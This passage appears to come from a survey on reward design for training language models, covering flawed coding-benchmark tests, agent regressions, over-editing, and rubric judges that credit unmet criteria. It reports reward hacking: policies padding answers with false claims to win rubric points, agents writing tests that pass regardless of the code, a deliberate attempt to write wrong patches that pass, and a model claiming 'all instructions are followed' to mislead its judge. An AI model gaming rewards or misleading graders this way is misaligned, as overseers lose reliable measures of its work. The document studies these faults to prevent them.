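Estimates for newer benchmarks depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE, the benchmark of feature requests from the previous section. About 40% gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, but several rounds of review by language models confirmed errors in only 12 of the 1,344 patches (0.9%).

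*TestJack*, another 2026 audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. It writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps those that the reference solution passes. These tests can still require something the task left open, so the 43.5% may include some valid solutions. Rajan's rule errs in the opposite direction because it leaves out unclear cases and anything the probes missed. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound.

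In direct attacks on the tests, Sonnet 5.5 tried to write a wrong patch that would pass for each task. It had one attempt without seeing the tests and one after reading them. It succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a version of SWE-bench Pro whose maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks. These attack rates count tasks that allow a wrong patch, while the rates of 0.9% and 43.5% count wrong patches among those that agents submitted.

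### Correct fixes that fail

Tests can also demand more than the request does. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

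In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three although the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

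The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to check, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Flawed tests are one cause of such failures, so this selection favoured tasks with flawed tests. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be about 16%.

An overly strict test gives a misleading training signal as well as a misleading score. Suppose all eight attempts at the duration task are correct, but a hidden test calls a helper function by a name that only one of them happens to use. Under an all-or-nothing reward, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.47 and the other seven get −0.35 each, so the policy learns to prefer that function name.

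A model can also pass such a test by remembering the original project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

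OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, while panels of five engineers per task classed 249 as broken.

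This audit looked for both errors. Besides strict tests and incomplete descriptions, it found tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to notice than strict ones, because nobody investigates bad work that passes the way they might investigate a puzzling failure.

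The findings also affect the training results in the previous section. Xu and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both used SWE-bench Pro to compare models before and after training. The same broken tasks affect both scores, so the comparison still has some value, but part of any gain could come from better guesses about requirements that the task descriptions leave out.

### How often agents break existing tests

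Pass-to-pass tests catch a large share of failures in some projects. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven coding agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Nearly all the tasks involve adding a feature. Scorch's existing tests mostly run calculations on random inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted library. Many features share the same compiler code, so one small mistake there can make many old tests fail.

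| Agent | Tasks passed | Patches that break an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| Codex 5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| Codex 5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 45.2% |

To pass a task, an agent must leave every old test working and also pass the tests it wrote for the new feature, so the number of tasks passed tends to fall as the number of patches with a regression rises. But both rose between Codex 5.3 and Codex 5.4, tasks passed from 72 to 77 and patches with a regression from 56 to 73. With one run per task, chance could explain part of the rise in regressions.

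Depending on the agent, 44% to 65% of failures included a regression. On DeepSWE, 16% of the failed attempts that Mehta and colleagues examined broke an old test. Scorch's shared code and thorough tests probably explain some of the difference. The instructions may explain more, because every task description told the agents not to run the test suite. An agent that can run the old tests has a chance to fix what it broke before it submits.

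The old tests also caught errors that the agents' own tests missed. Codex 5.5 had 19 failures in which every test it had written passed and only old tests failed, so these would have counted as successes without the old tests.

New tests written by the agent under evaluation are a weak check on the requested feature. Two language models checked for tests that would pass regardless of what the code did and found them in 25.5% of Qwen3's runs and 17.9% of Gemini 3.1's. A training reward that relied on the agent's own tests would encourage the policy to write easy ones.

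### Broken tests and damaging patches

The number of broken tests can fall sharply even when the share of patches that break tests does not. Alonso and colleagues gave their agent a map of the tests at risk, which cut failures on old tests from 562 to 155. But 25 of the 74 patches the agent submitted with the map (33.8%) broke at least one old test, compared with 26 of 86 (30.2%) without it.

Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 failures avoided. On one, the plain agent broke 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, described earlier, an empty patch replaced one that broke 80 tests. On all the other tasks combined, the number of broken tests fell only from 160 to 143.

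The fall from 322 broken tests to 12 would count as progress if the reward were the share of all tests passed, but not if the reward were all-or-nothing.

In another version, Alonso and colleagues told the agent to write tests first but didn't give it the map. Failures on old tests rose to 799, or 9.94% of those run, and the number of solved tasks stayed at 31. All three versions used the same model, so the experiment compares tools and instructions. It provides no evidence about a policy trained with pass-to-pass tests in its reward.

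### Requests that build on one another

Most training tasks contain a single request, but people who use coding agents often make one request after another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through each chain. Each request began in a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results.

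On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every hidden test passing at the end, although each agent completed 66% to 84% of individual requests. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the agent, a test that had passed earlier in the chain later failed.

Regressions were the most common reason for the first failure in a chain, accounting for 44% of first failures overall and 37% to 55% depending on the agent. A language model assigned these causes, and they are only approximate. In an earlier check, two models chose the same detailed cause for 55% of failures.

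Of the failures classed as regressions, 1,251 involved a test that had passed before. In 1,111 of those, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work. In one case, GPT-5.6 added a feature at request 8. In a later conversation, it saw from the project's history that the feature was very recent, concluded that there was no established behaviour to preserve, and redesigned it. Two tests from request 8 then failed.

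The project's original tests could not have caught most of this damage, because they were written before the behaviour that broke was added. Catching it would require adding each completed request's tests to the pass-to-pass set. A task with only one request has no earlier requests whose tests could be added, so it doesn't train a policy to protect its own earlier work.

Undetected errors also made later requests harder. Cuadron and Gupta had three agents attempt the same requests starting both from code that contained an undetected error and from the developers' correct code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher with the faulty code, though for one agent the difference could be due to chance.

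In a further experiment, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 points, but it also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, because the extra repair sometimes broke something else. The experiment shows that pressure to fix one failure can cause new ones when the agent cannot see which behaviour it must preserve, though this is not a training result, because the agents' weights did not change.

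### Changes that the tests do not need

A patch can pass every test and still contain changes that nobody asked for. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) looks for these changes by dividing successful patches into small blocks of changed lines, removing one block at a time, and rerunning the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded.

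The study covered 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. When Goel and colleagues ran extra inputs through the code with and without each of these blocks, 89% of the blocks they checked changed the code's behaviour. A policy that makes such changes earns the same reward as one that leaves them out, because no test distinguishes the two patches.

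"Unneeded" here means only that the tests don't require the block. The same tests classed 33% of the code blocks in the developers' own patches as unneeded. That figure fell to 3% under a stricter check, which also counted a block as needed if it made the same change in behaviour as the developers' patch. The agents' code contained slightly less unneeded material than the developers' code under the tests alone, but more under the stricter check.

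Goel and colleagues measured the tests' sensitivity directly by inserting 1,962 small bugs into patched code from 271 tasks. Existing regression tests in the same test files caught 45.6% of the bugs, tests that the agents had added caught 68.1%, and the tasks' official tests caught 77.1%. The existing tests were at a disadvantage because the bugs were in code that the patches had just changed.

Pass-to-pass tests alone cannot show which changes are needed. An automatic procedure that relied only on them could remove the entire fix, because the code passes them all without it.

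Goel and colleagues tried using the agent's own tests to represent the requested change. Their procedure removed a block whenever the available tests still passed without it.

| Tests used | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| The agent's own tests and the old tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

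Adding the old tests prevented some mistakes, but more than half of the removed blocks were still needed. Most of these implemented behaviour that neither set of tests covered. The procedure also worked on only 2,495 patches, because the others lacked a suitable test command or failed an initial check.

On SWE-bench Verified, models that solved more tasks left about as much unneeded code as the others, but on DeepSWE they left more. The rank correlation on DeepSWE between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed was −0.59. This may be because training on test results rewards broad changes that happen to satisfy more tests. Differences in the models' size, data or training could also produce the correlation. The study tested finished agents and did not train models under different rewards, so its results cannot separate these causes.

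### What maintainers reject

Project maintainers judge a patch by more than whether it passes the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

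The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a review of 296 patches by four maintainers from three projects. Many of the rejections concerned faults in how the code worked, not only its style, and these faults included failure to fix the underlying problem. Rajan used probes to look for this same error, but here people who knew the projects made the decision.

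Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, so a rejection rate of one half does not mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Neither set of tests measures readability or fit with the project. A reward meant to include them needs another check, such as a rubric.

The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and mid-to-late 2025, so the rate may differ for current models. The agents also couldn't revise their patches in response to the maintainers' comments, as human contributors normally do, so METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

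## What a policy learns from a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion

A rubric can cover qualities that tests miss, such as clarity or safe advice, but a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, so a worse answer scores higher. To separate these causes, they trained policies with judges of different quality, then compared the answers with and without a rubric.

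### Two training judges and an outside panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a dataset whose rubrics come from language models. For each subject, they ran GRPO once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used the same settings, with 16 attempts per prompt.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. The panel followed the same grading instructions as the training judges, and its verdicts did not affect the reward.

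On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by giving undeserved credit, which it did on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria.

Medical and science experts also labelled about 3,200 criteria per subject, on answers from older GPT-4 models. The panel members scored between 79 and 82 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. So the panel is a reasonable check on GPT-4o-mini, but this test gives little reason to trust any one panel member over GPT-OSS-120B when they disagree.

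### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

The exploitation rate measures how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's mistakes. It looks at criteria that the training judge newly credits during a stretch of training:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ all newly credited criteria

In medicine, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. These figures are conservative, because a criterion is left out of the count if even one panel judge accepts it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

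The policy improved at first. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9%, then fell to 36.0%, while the training judge's score was highest at the last checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between a training judge and a stronger judge in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

To learn how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each undeserved credit in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error recurred. The examples here apply them to the headache task.

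| Error | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Suggests paracetamol and explains why it is safer here | Suggests paracetamol without a reason |
| Treating implied content as stated | Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Advises care with painkillers when taking blood-pressure medicine |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Warns that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach |

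Fan and Yoon (2026) show in *MetaRubric* that some verdicts depend little on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead and left the required content, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. Some of the original credit may have been a mistake, in which case there was little to delete.

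One such mistake can reverse what the policy learns from an answer. Suppose that three of eight answers to the headache question explain the effect on blood pressure, one only hints at it, and four ignore it. If the judge credits the hint and the answers score the same on everything else, the vague answer gets an advantage of +1.00 instead of the −0.77 it would get with a correct verdict.

### A warning sign inside the policy

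Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write an answer with the rubric in its instructions. Then they computed the answer's log-probability, a measure of how likely the policy is to produce it, with and without the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap. A small gap means the policy has become likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

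The signal works because answers written with the rubric score well on it. Even the untrained model scored 75% on the medical prompts when given the criteria, about twice the GPT-4o-mini policy's best score without them. The gap narrowed as training improved the policy, but under GPT-4o-mini it began to widen again at about the time the panel's score peaked. In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score across checkpoints at between 0.91 and 0.97.

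A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel score within 0.13 points of the best for all three policy sizes. The checkpoint that the training judge scored highest had a panel score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, since it only compares the policy with its own rubric-guided answers. The gap kept narrowing until near the end of both runs with GPT-OSS-120B, although judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

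Five of the same researchers later turned the idea into a training method. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to imitate a frozen copy of the original model that can read the rubric. Training uses no judge. Across four models, rubric scores in medicine rose by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

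Mahmoud and colleagues' main result comes from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where judge error was comparatively low. They compared the final policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

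| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with the better judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons in science.

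These preferences depend partly on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it disadvantages a policy that has learned to write long lists.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same instructions, base model and medical data. One of its policies beat the untrained model on only 20.7% of prompts under these instructions, but on 88.6% under a different set. The paper does not report how a policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward performs under the second set, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain if the instructions changed.

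### Listing contents and listing errors

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in what the rubrics reward. They call a criterion presence-based if it rewards an answer for containing something, and absence-based if it rewards an answer for not containing something, such as false statements. The table breaks down the shares of weight given earlier and also shows how much of that weight the model earned on the medical prompts before and after training.

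| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Content that must not appear | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
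| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Safety disclaimers improved most, by 34.9 points. They are among the easiest criteria to satisfy, because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Specific statements, which require knowing the right fact, improved by only 12.5 points.

The absence-based criteria carry so little weight that they barely affect the total reward. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the average reward (0.902 × 14.9), while the loss on absence-based criteria removed about 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0). A policy that adds both a relevant fact and a fabricated one will usually increase its reward.

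The imbalance fits the earlier argument that contents are easier to list than errors. A doctor could list most of what a good answer to the headache question should contain: the effect on blood pressure, a safer painkiller, and when to seek help. But there is no limit to the possible faults. An answer could invent a dose, exaggerate a rare risk, repeat itself, or spend three paragraphs on migraine. The rubric's author can penalize the faults that come to mind, but the policy loses nothing for the others.

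A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" covers errors that nobody foresaw, but the judge has to check every claim in the answer, whereas a presence-based criterion only requires finding one. If the general criterion is pass-or-fail, the answer loses its credit at the first error, and further errors carry no penalty.

### Longer answers with more false claims

The policy's answers to the medical prompts grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. To see what else changed as the answers grew, Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints. They compared each answer with the average for its prompt, because hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern across checkpoints.

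Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer satisfied (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims, each with some chance of being wrong. Satisfying absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

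Similar results appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, where absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. Presence-based satisfaction rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while absence-based satisfaction barely changed. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects consistent with the more balanced rubric, but that balance can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases and the judges who scored quality saw no rubric.

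Rezaei and colleagues counted claims in a medical run that used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. During training, the number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that were false rose from 30.5% to 45.1%. False claims per answer therefore rose from roughly 5 to 17. Their own method, which uses no judge, ended with 25.8 claims per answer, 35.1% of them false. A language model did the fact-checking in both cases. Because this run used the weaker judge, we can't use these counts to separate the effect of judge error from that of an incomplete rubric.

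The growth in length also depends on the model. Rezaei and colleagues saw strong growth in Qwen2.5 models. Under GRPO, answers from Qwen3 models that reason before answering grew much less, and in science they became shorter. Results also vary by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which attributes the reversal to the summing of criteria rather than their content, found it in medicine, but in writing tasks judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained policy.

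### Changing only the reward

The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational. Many things change together during training, and the researchers ran each setting only once, without training a policy on a different mix of criteria. All the weights were positive, so absence-based criteria could only withhold credit. The researchers did not test whether adding negative criteria would reduce the damage, but they list that experiment and reweighting the existing criteria as next steps.

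Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested more directly what rewarding inclusion does. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts and changed only the reward. One reward was for covering a list of key points. Another was for grounding, meaning that no sentence in the answer is false or unsupported. A third combined both with a small reward for relevance.

| Reward | Share of answers fully grounded | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
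|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims and cut the share of fully grounded answers by more than half. Rewarding grounding alone had the opposite effect, because the policy could avoid errors by leaving things out. A second, Llama-based model showed the same trade-off.

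Grounding fell partly because answers got longer, and a single unsupported sentence fails a whole answer. During training, the share of supported claims changed much less than the share of fully grounded answers, which is consistent with the correlations in the medical runs. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding inclusion causes a policy to say more and make more mistakes, but it gives weaker evidence that each claim becomes less reliable.

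Ryu and colleagues ran the missing experiment with absence-based criteria. With the ordinary reward, they reproduced the earlier pattern. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 15.0 points, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell by 3.2. One trained policy answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off as "Qwen", and then started the answer again several times.

They tried two simple repairs, but neither helped much. One raised the weights of the existing absence-based criteria. The other added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim be correct.

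They then built a reward called FORK, which grades the answer sentence by sentence. A judge matches sentences to the criteria they help satisfy. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, while recall is the ordinary rubric score. In its basic form, the reward is their harmonic mean:

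reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer to the headache question has a rubric score of 0.8, and four of its ten sentences are necessary and correct, giving a precision of 0.4. Its reward is 0.53. Adding ten sentences of padding would leave the rubric score unchanged but lower precision to 0.2 and the reward to 0.32.

| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
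|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria given more weight | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria cover nearly the same qualities as FORK, so the difference probably comes from how those qualities count toward the reward. Almost every long answer contains something unnecessary, so a pass-or-fail criterion against padding may give nearly all long answers the same score, whereas the share of necessary sentences still separates slightly padded answers from heavily padded ones. In a simpler version of FORK, the judge decided directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct, without the credit system, and 44.0% of the resulting policy's answers beat the untrained model's.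 But that version kept the harmonic mean, which gives precision far more influence than two extra rubric criteria do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading by sentence.

FORK also had an advantage in the evaluation because the judge was instructed to value accuracy and brevity, which the reward also encouraged. On factual correctness, its policy scored 4.81 out of 7, compared with 3.77 under the ordinary rubric and 4.90 for the untrained model. The precision term prevented most of the loss in accuracy but did not make the answers more accurate than before training.

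## Writing negative criteria

Negative criteria that a language model writes in advance may have little effect. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without pitfalls, their criteria about common mistakes, and both policies scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. A pitfall is useful only if it names a mistake that the policy will make. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that their rubric-writing model, which worked from the question and a reference answer, could not predict those mistakes well enough. The alternative is to write the criteria after reading the policy's answers.

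### From a failure to a criterion

Writing negative criteria starts with collecting bad answers, especially ones that scored well. Training already discourages answers that score below their group's average, so it spreads the faults in higher-scoring answers. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, shows a language model 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, each labeled as scoring above or below its group's average. The method keeps a criterion the model proposes only if the flaw appears in at least two groups.

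The developer then decides whether each failure is a regression, a quality fault or an exploit, because the three need different checks. If an attempt at the duration task breaks the "2h" case, that is a regression, and a pass-to-pass test will catch it more reliably than a judge. Dangerous medical advice is a quality fault, which an expert should confirm. To find out whether a passage is an exploit, the developer can delete it and grade the answer again. If the score falls although the answer is no less useful, the reward for that passage was undeserved. *CARE* (2026) gives anti-exploit criteria their own label, so that breaking one cancels the whole reward.

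Failures on the headache task might lead to criteria like these.

| What some answers did | Kind of failure | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with "This covers everything you need to know" | Exploit | States that the answer is complete or accurate | −2 |
| Advised a double dose of lisinopril to offset the ibuprofen | Quality fault | Tells the user to change their lisinopril dose without asking a doctor | −8 |
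| Gave the same kidney warning three times | Quality fault | Gives the same warning more than once | −1 |

Each criterion describes one thing a judge can find in the text. A criterion like "tries to impress the grader" would make the judge guess at a motive, and one like "is unsafe or repetitive" would give the same penalty to two very different faults.

The judge usually sees one answer at a time, so it cannot detect that a phrase is overused across answers. In a Dynalize experiment on counselling, training without penalties raised the share of replies that opened with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%. The opening is harmless in one reply but a problem when most replies have it, so the penalty has to ban the opening itself.

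The size of a penalty should reflect how much other credit the fault should cancel. With a penalty of 5 for dangerous advice, a harmful answer to the headache question could still score 3 points, while a penalty of 8 leaves it with none. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise clinical research, deliberately sets the penalty for a fabricated citation at 6 points, more than the 5 points an answer can earn for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right.

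Before using a criterion, the developer should run it on answers known to be good. If it penalises one of them, either the answer has an unnoticed fault or the criterion is wrong. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded the human-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, the average scores were above 0.8 with rubrics from the strongest models. The recurring exception was criteria about which files to change, which sometimes specified the place or extent of an edit too strictly for the human-written fix to satisfy.

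Some evidence suggests that penalties drawn from real attempts help. The main reward in the Dynalize experiments was a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. On an external benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the counselling policy averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training with that reward alone and 3.84 with the penalties added. In creative writing, the penalties raised the average over the same period from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100. The gain might be larger or smaller when the main reward is a rubric, because rubrics and preference models have different weaknesses.

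Penalties can also overlap easily. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. Each violation subtracts 0.5, so if all five were active, a single unrequested explanation could subtract 2.5. A second language model checks proposed penalties for duplicates, but only against the active ones, so a retired penalty can return in different words.

### Negative criteria for a refactoring

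Coding tasks can combine negative criteria with tests. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes a benchmark of 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. In one task, the code that deletes a customer's internet domain is in a controller, the part of a web application that handles requests. The agent has to move this code into a separate function that the controller calls.

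Grading has two stages. A script first runs the tests on the original code and on the agent's version. No test may turn from pass to fail, and no test written for the new function may fail. The agent automatically fails the task if it edits a test file.

In the second stage, a judge (Claude Opus 4.5) reads the agent's changes and passes or fails each criterion in a rubric that human experts wrote for the task.

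| Group | Criteria in the domain task | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Code maintainability | Creates the new function, calls it from the controller, marks the domain for deletion and schedules the deletion job | Yes |
| Artifact cleanup | Removes four unused imports from the controller | Yes |
| Anti-patterns | Removes the deletion feature instead of extracting it; changes either of the job's two parameters | Yes |
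| Documentation | Updates comments and documentation (a general aim, not specific to this task) | No |

An attempt succeeds only if it passes all the tests and every required criterion.

The first anti-pattern is deleting the feature, a shortcut that can look like a tidy refactoring because it shortens the controller and leaves no duplicate code. The old tests would catch this only if one of them runs the deletion code. The second anti-pattern is changing the job's name or the label on its data, which other parts of the program may depend on. A test that checks only whether a job exists would miss either change. Both criteria name a specific act in a specific place, so the judge has little to interpret.

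Scale AI compared models using the same simple agent software. Each model passed all the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks. Rubrics separated the models more clearly. Weaker models met all the required criteria on fewer than 35% of tasks, while the strongest met them on up to 55%.

Incomplete work was the most common failure. Agents moved code into a shared module but left the old copy in place, updated only some of the callers, or forgot to remove unused imports. They rarely fell into the common anti-patterns. When they did, they had usually removed a feature instead of moving it, changed how a function must be called without updating its callers, or made two modules depend on each other.

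The agents may have caused damage more often than these results suggest. At least one test failed on 25% to 35% of tasks, because of either a regression or an error in the new code. The tests may have caught much of the damage that the anti-patterns did not cover.

### What a rarely triggered penalty contributes

If no attempt in a group commits a fault, the penalty for it has no effect on training. Suppose each attempt commits the fault with probability p and the penalty has weight w. Averaging the formula from Xu and colleagues over many groups gives the check's expected contribution to the advantages:

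2wp(1 − p)

| Share of attempts with the fault | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02w |
| 10% | 0.18w |
| 50% | 0.50w |

If 1% of attempts have the fault, about 92% of groups of eight contain no attempt with it. The penalty then contributes about 1/25 as much to the variance in reward as an equally weighted criterion that half the attempts meet.

A penalty for a rare fault is useful mainly if the fault becomes more common during training. A policy rewarded for removing old code might learn to delete a whole feature because that is easier than moving it. The penalty would then apply more often and have more influence, even at the same weight. Scale AI tested finished agents, so the rarity of anti-patterns in its results does not show how often they would appear in a policy trained on the same rubric.

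Removing an inactive penalty can be premature. Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the sampled attempts in a step triggers it. In the creative-writing run, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

Keeping a penalty for a rare fault also has a drawback, because judges make mistakes. Suppose 1% of answers contain the fault, and the judge detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would correctly penalise 9 and wrongly penalise about 50. About 85% of the penalties would fall on clean answers, and training would discourage whatever features led to the wrong flags. A penalty for a rare fault therefore needs a judge that very rarely flags clean answers, which is easier to achieve for a specific condition than for a general one.

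### Criteria against self-praise

The best-documented anti-exploit criteria target self-praise in answers. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving a high reward.

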